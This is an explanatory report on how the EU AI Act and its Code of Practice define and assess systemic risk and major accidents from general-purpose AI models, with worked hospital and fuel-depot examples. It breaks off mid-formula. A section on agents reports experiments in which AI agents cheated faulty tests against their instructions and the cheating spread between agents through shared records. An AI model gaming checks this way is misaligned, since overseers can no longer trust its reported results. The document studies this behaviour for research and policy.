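# Systemic risk and major accidents from general-purpose AI: how they are defined, assessed and reduced

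## General-purpose models, hazards and accidents: the basic terms

A general-purpose AI model is software trained on very large amounts of data that can do many kinds of work, such as answering questions, writing computer code, summarising medical notes and operating other programs. A few companies develop the most capable models, and many more organisations build products on top of them. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, places extra duties on the developers of the most capable models because those models could pose "systemic risk". Lawmakers included "major accidents" among the examples of this risk. Before these terms were applied to AI, economists used "systemic risk" for banking crises, and safety regulators used "major accidents" for disasters at chemical plants.

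### One model and the people who depend on it

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and that developers can integrate into a variety of other systems. The model itself is a very large set of numbers, produced by training, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. ChatGPT is a *system* in the Act's vocabulary, meaning a model together with a chat window, filters, stored conversations and links to other software.

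Suppose a company trains a model and sells access to it over the internet. Under the Act, this company is the *provider*, which develops a model and places it on the market. A software firm in another country buys access and writes a program for hospitals. The program sends a patient's notes to the model with an instruction to write a letter to the family doctor, then puts the reply on the hospital's letterhead. This firm is a *downstream provider*. A hospital that licenses the program becomes a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. A hospital doctor skims the letter and signs it, and the family doctor changes a prescription because of it. The route from the provider to that prescription is a *value chain*, a term that Article 3 does not define.

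Knowledge gets lost along the chain. The software firm never saw the training data, and the provider may have no idea that its model writes letters to family doctors. According to the European Commission's *Recital 101*, providers must document their models because downstream firms need a good understanding of them. Providers get less complete information about how downstream firms use their models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 ("the Code"), turns the Act's duties for the most capable models into practical steps. Companies that sign the Code keep a description of how their model fits into other products, but only as far as they know.

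Real hospitals have such chains. *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* (Bruce, 2026) collects the reactions of five health-system executives to a new link between OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare and Epic, a widely used program for patient records. OpenAI makes both the model and the product, so it is both provider and downstream provider, a case the Act's definition covers.

A bank may be using the same model as the hospital, inside another firm's program, to summarise loan applications, and neither need know about the other. *Reach* is the number of people and organisations that a model affects, directly or through products. In its published answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission includes the number of users among the criteria it can use to decide that a model poses systemic risk. The wider a model's reach, the more often a rare fault is likely to occur.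 A fault that spoils one answer in 100,000 will occur about once every hundred days in a program that produces a thousand answers a day, but ten thousand times a day if the model produces a billion answers a day across all its products.

### Risk, hazard and barrier

The Act defines *risk* as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. It does not specify how to combine the two. For example, one certain death a year and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a thousand deaths both average one death a year, but many people would not treat them alike.

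The other terms come from industrial safety, and a fuel depot can illustrate them. Suppose a pipeline feeds petrol into a tank that holds several thousand tonnes. The petrol is the *hazard*, a state or source that can lead to harm if conditions are unfavourable. It is present every day, almost always without incident. An *accident* is the unplanned event in which the harm occurs, such as when the tank overflows and the engine of a passing lorry ignites the vapour.

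A *barrier* is anything that stops a hazard from becoming an accident or limits the harm afterwards. The depot has several. An operator watches a level gauge and stops the flow when the tank is nearly full. If the operator doesn't stop it in time, a separate switch near the top of the tank closes the inlet valve. A wall around the tank holds any petrol that spills, and a strip of empty land separates the depot from the nearest houses.

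Suppose the gauge and the switch each fail once in 100 fillings. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 fillings. Now suppose that one technician maintains both, and once in 1,000 fillings makes a mistake that leaves both wrongly set. The double failure then happens about eleven times in 10,000 fillings, although each device, tested alone, looks almost as reliable as before. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several parts or barriers fail at once for one shared reason. A third device would help little if the same technician set that one too.

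With AI, the hazard may be a model's ability to find weaknesses in other people's computers, or its permission to open and close valves. Barriers include training the model to refuse certain requests, a filter that checks its answers, and a person who has to approve each action. If the filter runs on the same model, a trick that gets around the model's training may well get past the filter too. If a hospital keeps a second software supplier in reserve but both suppliers build on the same model, the second supplier gives little protection against a fault in that model.

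The comparison with petrol is loose because a model's hazards depend far more on its surroundings. An engineer can measure how much petrol is in the tank and look up its ignition temperature. For a model, the European Commission's *Recital 110* includes misuse, the model's degree of autonomy, its access to tools and the chance that someone removes its guardrails among the influences on systemic risk. The Code's glossary has no entry for hazard or barrier. Its nearest equivalents are "systemic risk source", a factor that might give rise to risk alone or together with others, and "mitigations", which include a company's internal governance as well as technical safeguards.

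### Two borrowed terms

In the *network sense*, which comes from finance, systemic risk is the risk that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to single parts of it. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) takes this definition from Kaufman and Scott. The evidence for such risk is that most or all of the parts move together. For example, a bank that cannot repay its debts first harms its own shareholders and depositors. If other banks have lent to it, they lose money too, some of them stop lending, and anxious customers queue outside banks that were sound the day before.

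A 2003 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, extended the term "systemic risk" from banking to health, transport, the environment and telecommunications, as Carey recounts. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates very large online platforms and search engines, later used the term without defining it. The term also gained a second meaning. In this *societal sense*, systemic risk is harm to society from the wide use of a technology, whether or not anything breaks. Carey points out that a financial crisis grows out of dependencies inside the financial system, whereas many of the risks from AI arise from interactions between a model and the society around it.

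A *major accident* is a single uncontrolled event whose harm passes a stated level of severity. The term comes from chemical safety. On 10 July 1976 a reactor at a chemical works near Seveso, north of Milan, overheated and released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly poisonous by-product, over the neighbouring towns. The authorities evacuated more than 700 people. In 1982 the European Community adopted its first directive on major-accident hazards, and its successors are still called the Seveso directives.

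### How both terms reached the AI Act

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by its uses. Software that screens job applicants could face strict duties, while a spam filter would not (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*). A model with thousands of uses had no obvious place in that scheme. Kutterer explains in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that the model's developer only had to cooperate with the firms that built on it.

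France, which chaired the Council of member states in early 2022, proposed separate rules for general-purpose systems before ChatGPT was released at the end of November that year. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, too soon after the release for ChatGPT to have shaped it much. These dates partly support Uuk, who disputes the claim by critics of the Act that ChatGPT took the lawmakers by surprise. Uuk says that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and others had warned of the gap in the Act in August 2021. Uuk works for the institute and helped to shape the provisions, so this is not a neutral account.

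Systemic risk became a legal category after ChatGPT. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring developers of "foundation models", roughly equivalent to general-purpose models, to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, democracy and many other things. Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council met in June, July, September, October and December of that year, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*.

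Drafts from the last weeks of negotiation show that "systemic risk" and "major accidents" were linked late. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note of 28 November, defines "systemic risk at Union level" in terms of serious harm to products, capital, services and society as a whole. It does not mention major accidents. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a draft of 6 December, lists them first among its examples. The final round of talks began that afternoon. France, Germany and Italy had pressed for codes of conduct in place of the rules, Agence Europe reported, but the negotiators settled the matter within the first 22 hours, apparently on the Parliament's terms. They agreed on the whole Act on 8 December.

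The list of examples went into the final Act almost unchanged, as Recital 110. A recital explains a law's purpose and creates no duty of its own. The examples range from major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors to effects on democratic processes and false content. The last is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". The recital shows the influence of chemical safety, banking and social criticism. Neither it nor Article 3 defines "major accident" or refers to the chemical rules.

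Carey thinks the hasty borrowing of the term "systemic risk" did damage. In Carey's view, it became a stand-in for uncertainty about what the models might do, and companies were left to decide much of what it covers. Kutterer is less critical and sees the new category as an extension of the Act's original approach, with a structure much like that of the Digital Services Act, where everyone has general duties and the top tier has heavier ones. The drafts support Carey's claim of haste. It is harder to tell whether more time would have produced a more precise term, because in 2023 there was so little experience of the harm in question.

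The Commission provided more detail when it published the Code on 10 July 2025. Nearly a thousand stakeholders had taken part in the wider drafting process, by Uuk's count, though the chairs responsible for the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties it covers. The Code covers systemic risk in much more detail than major accidents. Most of a long appendix is about systemic risk, listing the abilities, tendencies and circumstances that can give rise to it, and features that many such risks share, such as speed, chain reactions and damage that is hard to undo. "Risks of major accidents" is one item in a list of examples for companies to draw on when they look for risks, and the glossary doesn't define it. It is also not among the four risks that every signatory must assess, although one of those four, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm,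 includes accidents as well as attacks.

### A sudden disaster and a slow decline

Most academic writing on AI's systemic risks is about harms that develop gradually. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) selected 86 publications from an initial 1,781 and sorted the risks in them into 13 categories, including discrimination, loss of control and the erosion of democracy. They conclude that such risks rarely have a single source and tend to accumulate rather than strike suddenly. Because they started from the Act's broad definition and didn't judge how plausible each risk is, their review is weak evidence about which kind of harm will be more common. It still provides good evidence that rules for accidents alone would miss much of what worries people in the field.

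In a hypothetical accident at the fuel depot a few years from now, a program running on a general-purpose model schedules deliveries and has permission to open the inlet valves. One Sunday night a gauge sticks, the program treats the frozen reading as correct, and the tank keeps filling. The vapour ignites at ten past four and kills sixty people in the houses beyond the fence. The dead are named by noon, and within a month investigators can identify the gauge, the program and the minute when someone could still have closed the valve.

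By contrast, the harm from the hospital's letters builds up gradually. The model sometimes reports a suspected diagnosis as a confirmed one. Doctors usually catch the error, but once in a few hundred letters they miss it, and a patient takes an unnecessary drug or waits three months for the wrong specialist. No single case leads to more than an apology. Other hospitals buy the program. Family doctors learn to distrust hospital letters and order the tests again, so the queues for tests grow. Young hospital doctors, who have never written such a letter from scratch, lose the habit of asking how certain the diagnosis was. After ten years, other doctors can no longer act on a hospital letter, and nobody has opened an inquiry because no single event prompted one.

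## How harm from one widely used model spreads beyond individuals

Suppose one of the hospital letters reports a suspected diagnosis as confirmed, and the patient takes an unnecessary drug that damages her kidneys. A court can deal with her case because it has an identifiable victim, a defective product, a company that can pay, and a cause that a lawyer can trace by comparing the letter with the doctor's notes. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) argues that EU law at the time mostly approached harm from AI in this way. It relied on individuals to challenge a practice, and they generally had to show that the practice infringed one of their rights or injured them directly.

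Smuha, a legal scholar, thinks this framing misses a good deal, and gives the example of a facial-recognition system biased against people of colour. *Individual harm* falls on a person whom the system wrongly treats worse. *Collective harm* is the sum of these harms across everyone in that position. *Societal harm* is more than this sum, because it damages an interest that everyone shares, including people the system never scans. In this example, that interest is living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Similarly, people who never go to court still lose something if the courts stop being fair.

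Lawsuits by individuals also run into practical obstacles. Few patients would learn that a model had written their letter, and fewer could prove that it led to the wrong treatment. Smuha calls this the knowledge gap problem. A patient who waited three months for the wrong specialist has a real grievance, but it is probably too small to justify a lawyer's fee. Some people accept a practice because it suits them, even though it also affects others who never agreed to it. Responsibility is also hard to assign, because the hospital, the software firm and the provider each played a part. Smuha wrote before general-purpose models were widely used, and the longer value chain behind these models makes responsibility even harder to assign.

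Smuha favors environmental law as a model. Under it, any member of the public can ask an authority for information about pollution, and can challenge some public decisions in court, without showing that they were personally harmed. Smuha admits that the comparison is imperfect, because an oil spill is much easier to see and measure than damage to the rule of law.

### Three meanings of "systemic"

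The network sense of "systemic risk" comes from finance, where the term already covered several mechanisms. Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, found three in the literature. In a *big shock*, an event such as a deep recession hurts most banks at nearly the same time. In a *chain reaction*, unpaid debts bring down one bank after another, as long as each loss exceeds the lender's capital, which absorbs losses. In a *common shock*, one bank fails and depositors withdraw their money from banks with similar loans before they know whether those banks are in trouble. This can happen even if the banks owe each other nothing.

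The societal sense owes much to the OECD's 2003 report. The OECD's *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* deals with natural disasters, technological accidents, infectious diseases, food safety and terrorism, and with the growing vulnerability of the major systems that such events can disrupt. Later work by the risk researcher Ortwin Renn and others attached four traits to systemic risk, which Carey sets out. The hospital letters would have all of them:

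- *Complexity*: so many things affect a patient's treatment that nobody can easily isolate the model's part in it.
- *Uncertainty*: even someone who knew all the causes could give only probabilities for the outcome.
- *Ambiguity*: experts who agree on the figures may disagree about what they mean, for instance whether a family doctor who repeats a test is being wasteful or careful.
- *Ripple effects*: the harm travels beyond hospitals, to laboratories and insurers.

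These traits describe both how a risk spreads and how hard it is to understand. Almost any big social problem has them, so they don't help much in deciding which risks to leave out.

The *EU sense* is the AI Act's legal category, which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that research on finance has long looked for systemic risk in the interactions between institutions, not in the properties of one component. They also doubt that the category covers false statements by models, however widespread, because less advanced models make them too. If they are right, the mistakes in the hospital letters might not count as a systemic risk under the Act, however many patients they affect.

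The review by Uuk and colleagues mostly collected risks in the societal sense. It lists 13 categories of risk and 50 sources from which the risks arise. The sources include the dominance of a few models, connections between networks, harmful interactions between AI components and people's habit of trusting automated advice. These correspond roughly to four routes by which harm spreads: users of the same model fail together, a failure in one sector sets off failures in others, AI agents copy one another, and small harms pile up. Uuk and colleagues did not estimate how much harm spreads by any of these routes, so that evidence has to come from other work.

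### Many users fail together

If 1,000 hospitals each had a 1% chance in any year that their letter program would fail badly, an average of ten would fail each year. If the failures were independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far the yearly number typically strays from the average, would be the square root of 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 3. Most years would bring between seven and thirteen failures, and a year with twenty or more would come about once in three centuries. If all the hospitals instead used one model and failed only when it did, with a 1% chance each year, the average would still be ten, but all 1,000 would fail together once a century on average, with no failures in the other years.

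Real hospitals would fall somewhere between these extremes, where comparing them two at a time can be misleading. Suppose that in half of all years conditions are good and no hospital fails, while in the other half each has a 2% chance of failing. Or suppose that hospitals fail independently at a rate of just under 1%, but about once in 10,000 years a shared fault brings all of them down. In both cases the correlation between any two hospitals is about 0.01, which looks negligible, but only the shared fault could realistically leave the whole country without a working program.

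| What links the hospitals | Average failures a year | Standard deviation (rounded) | Chance that all 1,000 fail in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 3 | practically zero |
| Good and bad years | 10 | 10 | practically zero |
| A rare shared fault | 10 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| One model behind every failure | 10 | 100 | 1 in 100 |

An outage or a bad update can hit all of a provider's customers at once, much like the case in the last row. It is less obvious that wrong answers would be shared so widely, because hospitals could buy from different providers and hope that the models make different mistakes. Researchers call the use of the same algorithm by many decision-makers *algorithmic monoculture*, and some have tested whether a choice of providers is enough to avoid its effects.

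Different models' errors seem not to be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. Hospitals that each chose one of the best models might therefore share more errors than they expected. However, 33% is a low baseline, because an exam question often has one especially tempting wrong answer that people working independently would also choose.

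Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking each other's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it scored the less accurate models too high because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues' simulation of a job market had more mixed results. Each firm ranked real CVs and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got no interview from any firm. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, although some of them may have been unsuitable. The researchers then let each firm hire one person and each applicant accept one offer. When all firms used the same model, successful applicants got jobs they had ranked higher, because the top-ranked applicants had several offers to choose from. The firms did worse, because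 they were less likely to hire the people whom human raters had scored highest.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured the patterns the answers had in common with file-compression software, because texts with common patterns shrink more when compressed together than separately. After correcting for length and how often each character occurs, they found that pairs of models whose patterns differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of about −0.22. Once they had accounted for these patterns, differences in the answers' meaning did not help predict shared errors. A hospital that reads a few sample letters from two models and finds that they differ has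 therefore learned little about whether the models will make the same errors.

The results so far concern pairs of models, but the table shows that the correlations between pairs do not determine how often three or more models all fail at once. Chen (2026) proves this in general in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them missed the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1%. The result is fragile because it rests on only 17 problems, and a few errors in the answer key or the grading would look just like shared failure. Chen had already regraded all the answers once, after finding that the first grader misread wordy ones.

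### A failure in one sector reaches another

If the letter program stopped in every hospital on a Monday morning, patients who were ready to leave would have to wait for their paperwork. By evening the wards would be full and ambulances would be queuing outside. Care homes would have empty beds, and pharmacies would have no prescriptions to fill. These organisations would be affected even if they didn't use AI themselves. The banking literature describes a similar chain reaction, in which harm spreads through debts rather than through delayed patients and paperwork.

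Economists have measured such chains in banking, and the results are more reassuring than the metaphor of falling dominoes suggests. Kaufman and Scott describe a simulation of lending between American banks in early 1998. Even if lenders lost 40% of what they were owed, the failure of the largest borrower would have bankrupted only two to six other banks, which held less than 1% of all bank assets. When the large bank Continental Illinois failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had money in it. The government protected them, but congressional staff estimated that without this protection, a loss of 60 cents on the dollar would have made 27 of them insolvent, while a loss of 10 cents would not have made any insolvent. The other banks had limited their exposure and held enough capital to absorb the loss.

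These figures predate the 2008 crisis, so they set no upper limit on what can happen. They do show that connections alone don't produce a cascade, because it stops wherever there is a large enough buffer. A hospital's buffer would be spare beds, paper forms and staff who can still write letters by hand. There seem to be no comparable figures for a failure that starts in an AI model and spreads between sectors. It is also unknown how fast such a failure would spread. Kaufman and Scott thought that shocks outside finance usually travel slowly enough for firms to protect themselves, but Hacker and colleagues point out that cyber incidents can unfold in minutes or hours.

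Kaufman and Scott found that common shocks are more frequent than chain reactions, at least in the short term. AI could cause common shocks too. Suppose one hospital discovers that its AI program has been altering drug doses. Other hospitals use similar programs from other firms, can't quickly tell whether theirs have the same fault, and switch them off to be safe. Many of these programs are sound, but the hospitals can't use them until someone has checked, much as a sound bank loses deposits during a panic.

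### Agents copy one another

An *agent* is a program that uses a model to plan and carry out a task with tools and little human direction. When agents share a log or a chat, each agent's output becomes part of the others' input, so bad behaviour can spread among agents that would mostly have behaved well alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code tailored to the test.

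When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams of agents a shared record of earlier submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied considerably between models. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for its GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

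Agents may copy a cheat because they take "accepted" as permission, or because the record shows them how to do it. Vaid found evidence for both. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, a large drop that still left most agents cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing an earlier cheat, which was nearly always marked as rejected. The reviewer blocked almost every cheat it checked but did much less to stop the next agent from trying the same thing.

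Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating spreads from a single agent. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share at that point was 12%. None of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. But in a separate experiment, agents that went on to a new problem within the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents without earlier exposure to cheating. New agents that had only their predecessors' notes cheated 39% of the time, which suggests that clearing the shared context removes most of the effect.

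Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. All the agents in the networks also ran on the same model, so they were similarly prone to picking up a cheat. A network that included some Claude agents might have behaved quite differently.

Agents can also start cheating without a researcher's help. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One found a way to fool the grading program, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter reported the cheating. In other incidents, it is harder to tell whether agents influenced each other or were already inclined to misbehave. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes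 bad behaviour that seems to have spread through a message board. The agents that found the board were probably already exploring ways to cheat, so it may have influenced them less than it appears.

### Small harms pile up

If 1,000 hospitals each send 300 letters a day, and one letter in 300 contains an error that the doctor misses, there will be 1,000 missed errors a day, or about 365,000 a year, most of them too small for anyone to investigate. Some of the harms, such as the price of a repeated test, end when the error does, but others, such as family doctors' distrust and young doctors' lack of practice, build up.

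Uuk and colleagues found that gradual harms of this kind are typical of the literature, and they compare them to climate change. Their review can't show how fast these harms accumulate, and measurements of gradual accumulation are much harder to find than measurements of shared errors or copying between agents.

Smuha notes that societal harm tends to appear long after the practice that causes it began, and that it usually comes from many repetitions by many organisations, so no single one looks responsible. While only some hospitals have the letter program, researchers can check whether their patients have more repeated tests than other patients, but once every hospital has it, there is no comparison group. Smuha proposes a public body, modelled on the European Environment Agency, to gather information on societal harm. It could break an abstract interest such as the rule of law into measurable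 elements, as some existing indexes do.

A slow decline can also make a sudden failure worse. If the program breaks down after ten years, the hospital's doctors are supposed to write the letters by hand, but many of them have never done it.

### Is "systemic" more than "large"?

Several years before the paper with Scott, Kaufman (1999) called systemic risk "a scare term" in *The Myth of Systemic Risk*, saying that regulators use it to justify their own actions. Taylor is less hostile in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, but argues that the term needs a clear definition and a way to measure it, because without them nothing limits which failing firms a government may rescue. With AI, too, if "systemic" only means that a harm has many victims, the word adds nothing to "large", and a regulator could claim authority over almost anything. Kaufman and Scott make a similar criticism of the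 "big shock" definition, which leads economists to find systemic risk most often, almost by definition, but doesn't explain how the damage spreads.

Failures do more harm when they happen together, as the example of the 1,000 hospitals shows. The average is ten failures a year whether the hospitals fail independently or all at once, so looking only at expected failures would miss the difference. When ten hospitals fail, the other 990 can lend staff and take patients, but when all 1,000 fail, no hospital is left to help.

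Hospitals also learn much less about the risk from experience when they share a model. If failures were independent, there would be about a hundred in ten years, enough to learn what goes wrong and how often. With one shared cause, there is a 90% chance of no failures in ten years. A hospital director could reasonably conclude from that record that the program was safe, although the chance of a nationwide failure the next year would still be 1%.

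At least in the network sense, "systemic" adds a testable claim that the failures depend on one another. One way to test it is to imagine replacing the shared model with 1,000 unrelated models of the same quality. A simultaneous failure in every hospital would become very unlikely, as would cascades that start from such a failure. Cheating would probably spread less among agents, given how much the models in Vaid's experiments differed. The slow decline in the letters would hardly change, because family doctors would still learn to distrust what hospitals send them if 1,000 unrelated programs each made an error in one letter out of 300.

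By that test, the decline is large but not systemic in the network sense. Smuha's argument gives a different reason to treat it separately from ordinary harm, since no patient's claim would cover doctors no longer being able to rely on the letter. To detect the decline, a regulator would need different evidence, such as the rate of repeated tests, because it could happen without any recorded failures.

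## How the EU's AI Act defines systemic risk and picks the models it covers

Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain. The slow decline in the hospital letters would probably not count, because the definition starts from what the most advanced models can do. Article 51 separately determines which models are classed as "with systemic risk", mainly by how much computation went into training them. A company therefore uses Article 51 to find out whether it has extra duties, and Article 3(65) to find out which risks those duties cover. Several disputes about the category come from cases where the two provisions don't match.

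### The three conditions

High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced general-purpose models can do, according to the European Commission's copy of the definitions. This standard rises whenever a company releases a better model. Suppose that in 2024 one model was the best in the world at finding weaknesses in software, but by late 2026 it is far behind the leaders. Its capability no longer counts as high-impact, although a hospital that hasn't updated its computers since 2024 is still just as exposed to it.

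The words "specific to" in the Act's definition of systemic risk can be read narrowly or broadly. Read narrowly, they cover only risks that weaker models don't pose at all, which excludes fraudulent emails because an old model can write them. Read broadly, they also cover risks that the newest capabilities make much worse. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, reproduced by PPC Land (2025), describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, which is close to the narrow reading. But in its published answers to questions about the Act, the Commission also includes large-scale harm from other models with "an equivalent impact".

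Under the narrow reading, a risk oddly drops out of the definition when ordinary models catch up, which is also when the most people can cause it. The reading still has some merit, because once hundreds of cheap models can do the same harm, extra duties on a handful of leading companies would prevent little of it.

The condition about the Union market covers more than economic effects. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from damaging effects on people's health and safety, on public security, on fundamental rights or on society more broadly. These effects need only be reasonably foreseeable, so a regulator doesn't have to wait for the harm. The EU's legal powers probably explain much of the wording. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites Article 114 of the EU treaty, the usual basis for laws that harmonise rules across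 the single market. Neither the original Act nor the amendment sets a numerical threshold for a "significant" impact.

The hospital letters easily meet the value-chain condition, since a fault in the model passes through the software firm's program to every hospital that uses it. The Act's wording describes harm that passes from a model to the products built on it, even if no hospital's failure causes another's. This differs slightly from the network sense of systemic risk, in which one institution's losses spread to others, as in a banking crisis.

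A biological attack fits this condition less well, because a pathogen made with a chatbot's help spreads through infected people, not through software products. Arguably, though, the danger does multiply along the chain, since every product built on the model offers the same help. Such attacks evidently qualify under the Code, which includes them among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

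Recital 110, which gives the examples, is broader than the definition. Under the recital, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in its life. The recital's examples include major accidents, models that copy themselves or train other models, models that control physical systems, and discriminatory content. It doesn't define major accidents. Weak models can also produce discriminatory content, so that example fits poorly with a definition tied to the most advanced models. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but not to override its articles, so the narrower definition would normally prevail.

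### How the Code fills in the definition

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code, includes an appendix on the nature of systemic risks. Its three "essential characteristics" repeat the conditions of Article 3(65) almost word for word. Six "contributing characteristics" help companies recognise such risks, but the Code doesn't specify how many a risk needs. The table applies all nine characteristics to an attack on hospital computers through flaws that an advanced model found, and to the decline in the letters. The answers in the table are rough judgements that don't come from the Code.

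| Characteristic | Attack on hospital computers | Decline in hospital letters |
|---|---|---|
| *Essential:* specific to high-impact capabilities | Yes, while weaker models can't find the flaws | Probably not |
| *Essential:* significant impact on the Union market | Yes, if it hits many hospitals | Yes, after some years |
| *Essential:* can spread at scale across the value chain | Arguably | Yes |
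| *Contributing:* grows with capability | Yes | Doubtful |
| *Contributing:* grows with reach | Partly | Yes |
| *Contributing:* can happen faster than people can respond | Yes | No |
| *Contributing:* can trigger other risks or chain reactions | Yes | Possibly, through longer queues for tests |
| *Contributing:* hard or impossible to reverse | Partly | Yes, if doctors lose the skill |
| *Contributing:* a few actors or events cause disproportionate harm | Yes | No |

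The "doubtful" entry points to a weakness in the whole approach. Recital 110 and the Code both assume that risk rises with capability. That makes sense for attacks, since a better model gives an attacker more help, but a better model also makes fewer ordinary mistakes. The harm from those mistakes may still grow if doctors come to trust the model and stop checking its letters, or if hospitals give it more important work, but that harm depends as much on how people use the model as on what it can do.

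The Code's four *specified systemic risks* are mostly about attacks. Every signatory has to assess them:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks* come from models that enable attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to design or obtain a weapon.
- *Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
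- *Cyber offence* covers models that enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation* is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A model that misreads a fuel gauge or overstates a diagnosis in everyday use doesn't clearly fall under any of these. A signatory would have to identify such a risk for itself. To help, the Code lists five broad types of risk (to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and a longer set of examples. It also lists "lack of performance reliability" among the possible sources of systemic risk. Where the appendix is unclear, signatories must interpret it in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of the harm and the definition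 in Article 3(65).

### A modest model that everyone uses

Unlike the AI Act, the EU's Digital Services Act lists the systemic risks that very large platforms and search engines must assess, instead of defining the term. These are illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, effects on elections, public debate and public security, and effects on gender-based violence, public health, children and people's well-being. The rules apply to any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however simple its technology.

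A company with a list of risks knows which ones to look for but has little guidance when a new kind appears. A definition can cover new risks but leads to arguments about what it includes. With the Code, providers of AI models have both a definition and a list. A more important difference is that the Digital Services Act selects companies by how many people they reach, while the AI Act selects them mainly by how capable their models are.

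Suppose the 1,000 hospitals all switch to a small, cheap model that is three years behind the best but writes acceptable letters. A bad update could still stop the letters in every hospital on the same morning. The calculations in the previous section would give the same results as for an advanced model, because they depended on how many hospitals shared the model and how often it failed, not on its capabilities.

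Yet the risk from this model is hardly specific to high-impact capabilities, and there are reasons to leave it out. The AI Act has separate rules for certain uses of AI, however capable the underlying model is, and a hospital may be better placed than the model's developer to arrange a backup. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code say they want the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. But the rules for particular uses might not address this risk, since they may apply to each hospital's program separately without anyone counting how many hospitals depend on the same model.

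The Act does give the Commission a way to cover a widely used model. *Recital 111* accepts a large market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, and Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model whose "impact" is equivalent. The provider of a designated model must then assess systemic risks, but the Act defines these as specific to high-impact capabilities. If the model lacks those capabilities, its provider could argue that there is nothing to assess. The Commission could reply, in line with its published answers, that "equivalent impact" is enough. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

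### How a model enters the category

The European Commission's *Article 51*, a copy of the classification rule as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists two ways a model can be classified as having systemic risk. Either evaluators establish, using suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, that it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission designates it. Because capabilities are hard to measure, especially before a model is finished, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

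A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The Act's threshold is based on the total number of these operations used to train a model. Some commentators, including Carey, mistakenly describe it as operations *per second*, which would measure a computer's speed.

For a language model, a common approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

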